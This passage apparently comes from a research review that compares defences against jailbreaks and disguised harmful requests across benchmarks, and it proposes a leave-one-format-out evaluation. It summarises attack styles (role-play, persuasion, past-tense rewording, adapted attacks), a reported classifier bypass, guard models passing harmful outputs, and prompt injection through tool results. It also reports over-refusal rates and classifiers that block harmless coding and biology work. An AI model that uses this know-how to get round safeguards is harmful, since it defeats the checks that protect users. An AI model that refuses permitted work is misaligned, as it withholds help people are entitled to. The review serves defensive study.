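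Anthropic chose to accept many false positives. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It also reports that, shortly after the launch, Amazon researchers found a bypass that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often, so it makes the model less useful in a common task format, much as extra refusals did in training.

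Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. After the retraining, questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology mostly went through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

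Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable. Its classifiers produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 systems for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent also used a two-stage design, in which a fast classifier detected sensitive subjects such as biology and a more compute-intensive check ran only on those conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) said that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest risk level for cybersecurity, and that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

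## Comparing the remedies on formats they were not trained on

No published study appears to train models with each of the main remedies on the same data and then test them all on a task format missing from that data. The closest comparisons use disguised chat requests, and their results differ on which remedy works best.

### Three remedies on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

*Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compares its safety-reasoning method with representation rerouting and latent adversarial training. Each method started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates.

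| Test requests | Prompts | Original model | Safety reasoning | Representation rerouting | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 200 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Role-play | 200 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Pretended cipher | 200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Past tense | 100 | 21% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Persuasion | 50 | 32% | 26% | 4% | 2% |

Only the last two rows are useful for comparing the methods, because the original model was already safe on the other tests. It gave harmful answers to 16 of the 50 persuasion prompts, and the reasoning version gave 13. The model trained with rerouting gave two, and the one with latent adversarial training gave one. The gap of 11 or 12 prompts between the reasoning version and these two representation methods is unlikely to be chance, but the two differ from each other by only one prompt.

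The comparison can't separate the effect of each method from the effect of its training data, because the three models learned from different examples. Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model themselves and used the released versions of the other two. The researchers also say that reasoning could complement the other two methods, but they did not train a combined model.

The comparison gives no over-refusal figures for the three models. This matters most for rerouting, because in tests by Yousefpour and colleagues, the released circuit-breaker model failed to answer almost half of a set of harmless prompts that look like attacks. The judge in the comparison, Llama Guard 3, labels responses only as safe or unsafe, so nonsense probably counts as safe. Some of rerouting's advantage on persuasion may therefore come from a general tendency to break down on unusual prompts.

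All the tests are also reworded chat questions, so they don't rank the methods for code or agent tasks.

### Comparisons that give a different order

Rerouting did much worse in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026), which tested three training methods on four reasoning models. Circuit breakers, the rerouting method, improved only one of the four. Training on SafeChain, a set of safety examples that include written reasoning, still left a harmful response rate of nearly 10% in most cases. The paper's own method, SafeReAct, tries to restore safe behaviour that reasoning training has suppressed, and it brought the rate close to zero on two sets of harmful requests.

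The researchers suggest that circuit breakers failed because the other three models, all based on Qwen, wrote answers very different from those in the circuit-breaker training set. If so, a change of task format could cause the same problem.

Training on representations can also mean something quite different from rerouting. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, started with pairs of prompts, one plain and one containing the same request inside extra text. In one method, the model first answers the plain prompt and then learns to give that answer to the wrapped one. In the other, the model learns to process the end of the wrapped prompt as it originally processed the end of the plain one. If $h(x)$ is the representation during training and $h_0(x)$ is the representation before training, the second method minimises the average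 of

$$\|h(x_{wrapped})-h_0(x_{plain})\|^2$$

over the model's layers and the words that both prompts share at the end. Training on every position made the model unstable. Both methods made Gemini 2.5 Flash less vulnerable to disguised requests, but training on the answers worked better than training on the representations.

Consistency training is attractive for new wrappers because the model writes its own training answers. But the method relies on the assumption that the wrapper shouldn't change the response, which is true of a role-play disguise but not of an ordinary task. If a user asks the model to translate a question, it should output the translated question, not an answer. A developer would need to choose a different target response for each task, which would make the method somewhat less simple.

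Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, ran the best-controlled comparison of training methods. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in four ways: supervised training on written reasoning, DPO, reinforcement learning without reasoning, and their own method, TARS, which combines reinforcement learning with reasoning. All four used the same prompts and roughly the same amount of computation.

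The researchers trained five models with each method, varying the share of harmful requests among the 2,000 prompts from 10% to 90%. The results form a curve for each method, showing how much safety it gains as it refuses more harmless questions. The curves make it visible when a model looks safest just because its developers chose a stricter balance.

TARS had the best curve. Reinforcement learning without reasoning beat supervised training with reasoning on average, so the training method mattered at least as much as whether the model wrote its reasoning. Reinforcement learning without reasoning did better than supervised training with reasoning when another model rewrote the requests, but worse against an automated search that used the model's internals.

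Kim and colleagues also retrained two circuit-breaker models without XSTest, the benchmark they used to measure over-refusal. TARS did slightly better than the Llama version, while the Mistral version often answered harmless questions with gibberish. This contradicts the order in the first table, although the circuit-breaker models were larger and had different training data. TARS was also trained on disguised requests and on prompts that had succeeded against its starting model.

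### Answer-Then-Check against 13 other defences

*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison. In its method, Answer-Then-Check, a model first summarises its planned answer in up to five sentences. It then checks the summary against a safety policy and either answers or refuses. The user sees only the final answer or refusal. The idea is that the planned answer usually reveals the purpose of a request, even when the request disguises it.

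Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 80,000 examples, of which 45,000 were harmless. They also trained a version with reinforcement learning and compared both with 13 other defences. OpenAI has not released the training data for deliberative alignment, so Cao and colleagues built their own version from the same 80,000 requests. Its model checks the request without planning an answer. The table shows the share of safe responses to two kinds of disguised request and the share of harmless questions answered on two tests. GuardReasoner is a separate guard model that reasons before its verdict, and RealSafe-R1 is a model trained on safety reasoning.

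| Defence | Safe, rewritten requests | Safe, persuasion | XSTest answered | OKTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, nothing added | 31.3% | 54.6% | 94.4% | 89.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, nothing added | 84.7% | 94.2% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 45.7% | 67.7% | 93.2% | 84.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 72.8% | 98.1% | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| Deliberative alignment, rebuilt | 84.7% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 87.7% |
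| Answer-Then-Check, supervised | 89.8% | 96.8% | 97.2% | 88.7% |
| Answer-Then-Check, reinforcement learning | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 95.3% |

Answer-Then-Check comes out ahead on both safety and over-refusal, but its lead over deliberative alignment is smaller than it appears in the table. OpenAI's deliberative alignment includes reinforcement learning and the rebuilt version does not, so the rebuilt version is best compared with the supervised row for Answer-Then-Check. The difference between those two is 16 of 313 rewritten requests and four of 313 persuasion prompts. Planning an answer first may help, but most of the improvement over ordinary models seems to come from what the two methods share.

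The training data also contained more than 7,000 harmful examples disguised with the same two techniques. The supervised version and the rebuilt deliberative alignment had the same advantage. The guard models and commercial models did not train on this dataset.

A task format that disguises a harmful request can also mislead a guard model that reads it. Cao and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 both as a defence, where it read the disguised request and the response, and as a judge, where it read the plain request and the response. On the disguised requests, it let through 168 of 313 responses that it then judged harmful. A newer guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, did better but still allowed harmful responses to about 29% of these requests.

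The size of the gains also depends on the judge, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns. On the same rewritten requests, Llama Guard rated supervised Answer-Then-Check 45 points safer than a model trained on WildJailbreak's ordinary responses, while a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark rated it 21 points safer.

### Leaving some attacks out of training

Cao and colleagues also trained a version of Answer-Then-Check on WildJailbreak requests alone, without examples from the other attack tools. Its results are closer to a test on unseen material. The table compares this version on Qwen2.5-7B with the full version and with ordinary training on WildJailbreak. The figures are the share of responses that the HarmBench classifier labeled safe.

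| Training | Examples | Rewritten requests | Rewriting with a wider search | Varied role-play templates | Average, eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses | 262,000 | 69.0% | 47.9% | 99.4% | 78.6% |
| Answer-Then-Check, WildJailbreak only | 63,000 | 86.6% | 78.9% | 75.1% | 87.9% |
| Answer-Then-Check, full data | 80,000 | 93.9% | 90.1% | 95.8% | 95.5% |

None of the three training sets included the wider search, yet the full version did 11 points better against it than the smaller one. Training on more varied attacks evidently helped against a new attack, as in the WildJailbreak experiments.

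The smaller version was better than ordinary training on average, but the role-play column shows that it was 24 points worse on that attack. A second judge also found it worse there. Cao and colleagues nevertheless describe it as consistently better. Adding a few hundred examples of the attack to the training data almost eliminated the deficit, so a developer who looked only at the full version would not know that the method had been weak on role-play.

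### Comparisons that include agent tasks

No study appears to compare safety reasoning, representation training and output classifiers on agent tasks. Loye and colleagues compared supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning on several agent benchmarks, but all three train the agent on its own responses and tool calls.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) compares a Qwen2.5-7B agent that makes explicit safety checks with one that reasons in a single general block. On AgentHarm, the agent with explicit checks refused 87% of harmful tasks, while the other refused 59%. On a second benchmark, removing the checks also made the agent more vulnerable to malicious instructions, including ones hidden in tool results.

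The harm score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of the harmful work an agent completes, rose only from 0.09 to 0.12. This means the second agent did little harmful work on many of the extra tasks it didn't refuse. Comparing refusals alone would make the two agents look much further apart than comparing their actions.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is the wrong thing to compare. Whether an agent's action is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, and the paper holds that the text the model sees doesn't include this information. It recommends using permissions outside the model to limit what an agent can do. The argument is strongest for actions such as payments, where the same tool call can be proper or improper. It goes too far for openly malicious tasks, which a model can recognise from the request. Also, in the jobs that Yang and colleagues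 designed, an agent could often find out what it was allowed to do by reading the files.

Content classifiers also need a separate test on actions. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), Llama Guard 4 scored only 50% on agent scenarios when it was shown the proposed action alone. The paper attributes this to the classifier's training data, which covers harmful content but includes few harmful actions.

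### Fixed prompts and people who adapt

Most of these comparisons use prompts written before the defence existed. Such prompts often exploited a particular weakness in an older model, and a defence can remove that weakness while leaving others. An attacker working on the finished system sees which attempts fail, changes them and keeps whatever works.

Cao and colleagues measured part of this difference. They produced their rewritten requests by attacking GPT-4o-mini, and they also ran the same attack directly against some of the trained models. Supervised Answer-Then-Check on Llama gave 89.8% safe responses to the prepared requests, but only 69.7% to requests adapted to the model itself. The reinforcement-learning version fell only from 98.7% to 96.8%. The researchers did not run the adapted attack on the rebuilt deliberative alignment because of its cost, so the small gap between the two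 supervised methods may not hold under that attack.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with adapted attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

The same problem arises with task formats. Suppose a model's attack success rates in five formats are 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 64%. The average is 14%, but a user who finds the fifth format will succeed 64% of the time. A comparison should therefore report the worst format as well as the average.

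### Leaving out one format at a time

A fair test would have to control the training data and the task format together. It could work as follows.

1. Choose one model that can already do every task in the test. It should have either no safety training or safety data that anyone can inspect.
2. Write the same harmful aims in each format, such as a chat question, a document to extend, a program to finish and a job with tools. Give each one a harmless version with similar length, vocabulary and tools.
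3. Train every remedy on all the formats except one. Use the same requests and the same number of examples for each remedy.
4. Test every remedy on the missing format, then repeat the training with a different format left out.
5. For each format, record how often the model completes the harmful task, refuses the harmless one and completes the harmless one.

Researchers disagree about whether a model should translate or summarise harmful text. The four formats in step 2 avoid most of that dispute because in each one the model would supply new harmful material or take a harmful action.

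A comparison on equal data can start every remedy from the same requests, but the training examples must differ because refusal training needs refusals, rerouting needs harmful answers, and a classifier needs labels. The remedies also require different amounts of computation, which a report should give alongside the results.

Developers must also avoid using the missing format to choose any settings. Otherwise, they could adjust a classifier's threshold until it happened to work on that format. They must remove the harmless safety examples in that format as well as the harmful ones. If they removed only the harmful programs from the training data, the model could learn that every request for code is acceptable.

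Let $a_f^{(-f)}$ be the attack success rate in format $f$ for a model whose safety data did not include that format. With $K$ formats, the average for unseen formats is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{f=1}^{K}a_f^{(-f)}$$

The next table shows how this can reverse a ranking. All its numbers are invented.

| Format tested | Remedy A, format in training | Remedy B, format in training | Remedy A, format left out | Remedy B, format left out |
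|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat question | 2% | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| Document to extend | 2% | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| Program to finish | 4% | 8% | 38% | 18% |
| Job with tools | 4% | 8% | 48% | 24% |
| Average | 3% | 7% | 32% | 16% |

A developer who trains and tests on all four formats would choose A, because its attack success rate is less than half of B's. But A has learned each format separately, and its rate rises by 29 points when a format is left out of training, compared with nine points for B. If users keep inventing new tasks, B is the safer choice, even though it does worse than A on every familiar one.

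Results on harmless tasks could change the choice again. Suppose that when code is left out of training, B refuses 60% of the harmless programs and A refuses 5%. B's 18% would then reflect a general reluctance to answer unfamiliar requests. Training each remedy at several levels of strictness, as Kim and colleagues did, would show whether B is still safer when both refuse the same share of harmless tasks.

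A low attack success rate can also mean that the model can't do the task. If a hypothetical agent completes 20% of the harmful jobs and only 25% of the harmless ones, it does harmful work nearly as often as ordinary work. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on computer tasks, GPT-6.1-sol on a high reasoning setting carried out the harmful action in only 0.2% of runs, but 93% of its runs reached the step limit without finishing. Models in the study's open-weight and flagship groups completed between 91.8% and 99.6% of the harmless versions, so neither inability nor blanket refusal explains their results.

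Small tests can't reliably rank remedies with similar attack success rates. If the true rate is 20%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points with 50 prompts, the number used in the first table's persuasion test, and 1.8 points with 500.

Researchers already use this design to test detectors on kinds of attack left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. The researchers removed one of four attack families from both training and validation, tested on that family and repeated the process. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool, so the test doesn't show how the detector treats harmless prompts in an unfamiliar style.

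*AttentionSwitch* did the reverse and trained on one kind of attack at a time. Whichever kind it used, the average rejection rate for attacks was between 96.4% and 98.3%, and the over-refusal rate was between 10.3% and 11.4%.

The full test on formats would not take much compute for small models. Four remedies and four formats need 20 training runs, 16 that each leave out one format and four that include every format. Running each one three times would bring the total to 60. Cao and colleagues found that 500 examples gave results comparable to those from their full dataset, and circuit breakers also train quickly. Most of the work would go into writing the matched tasks and checking the results by hand.
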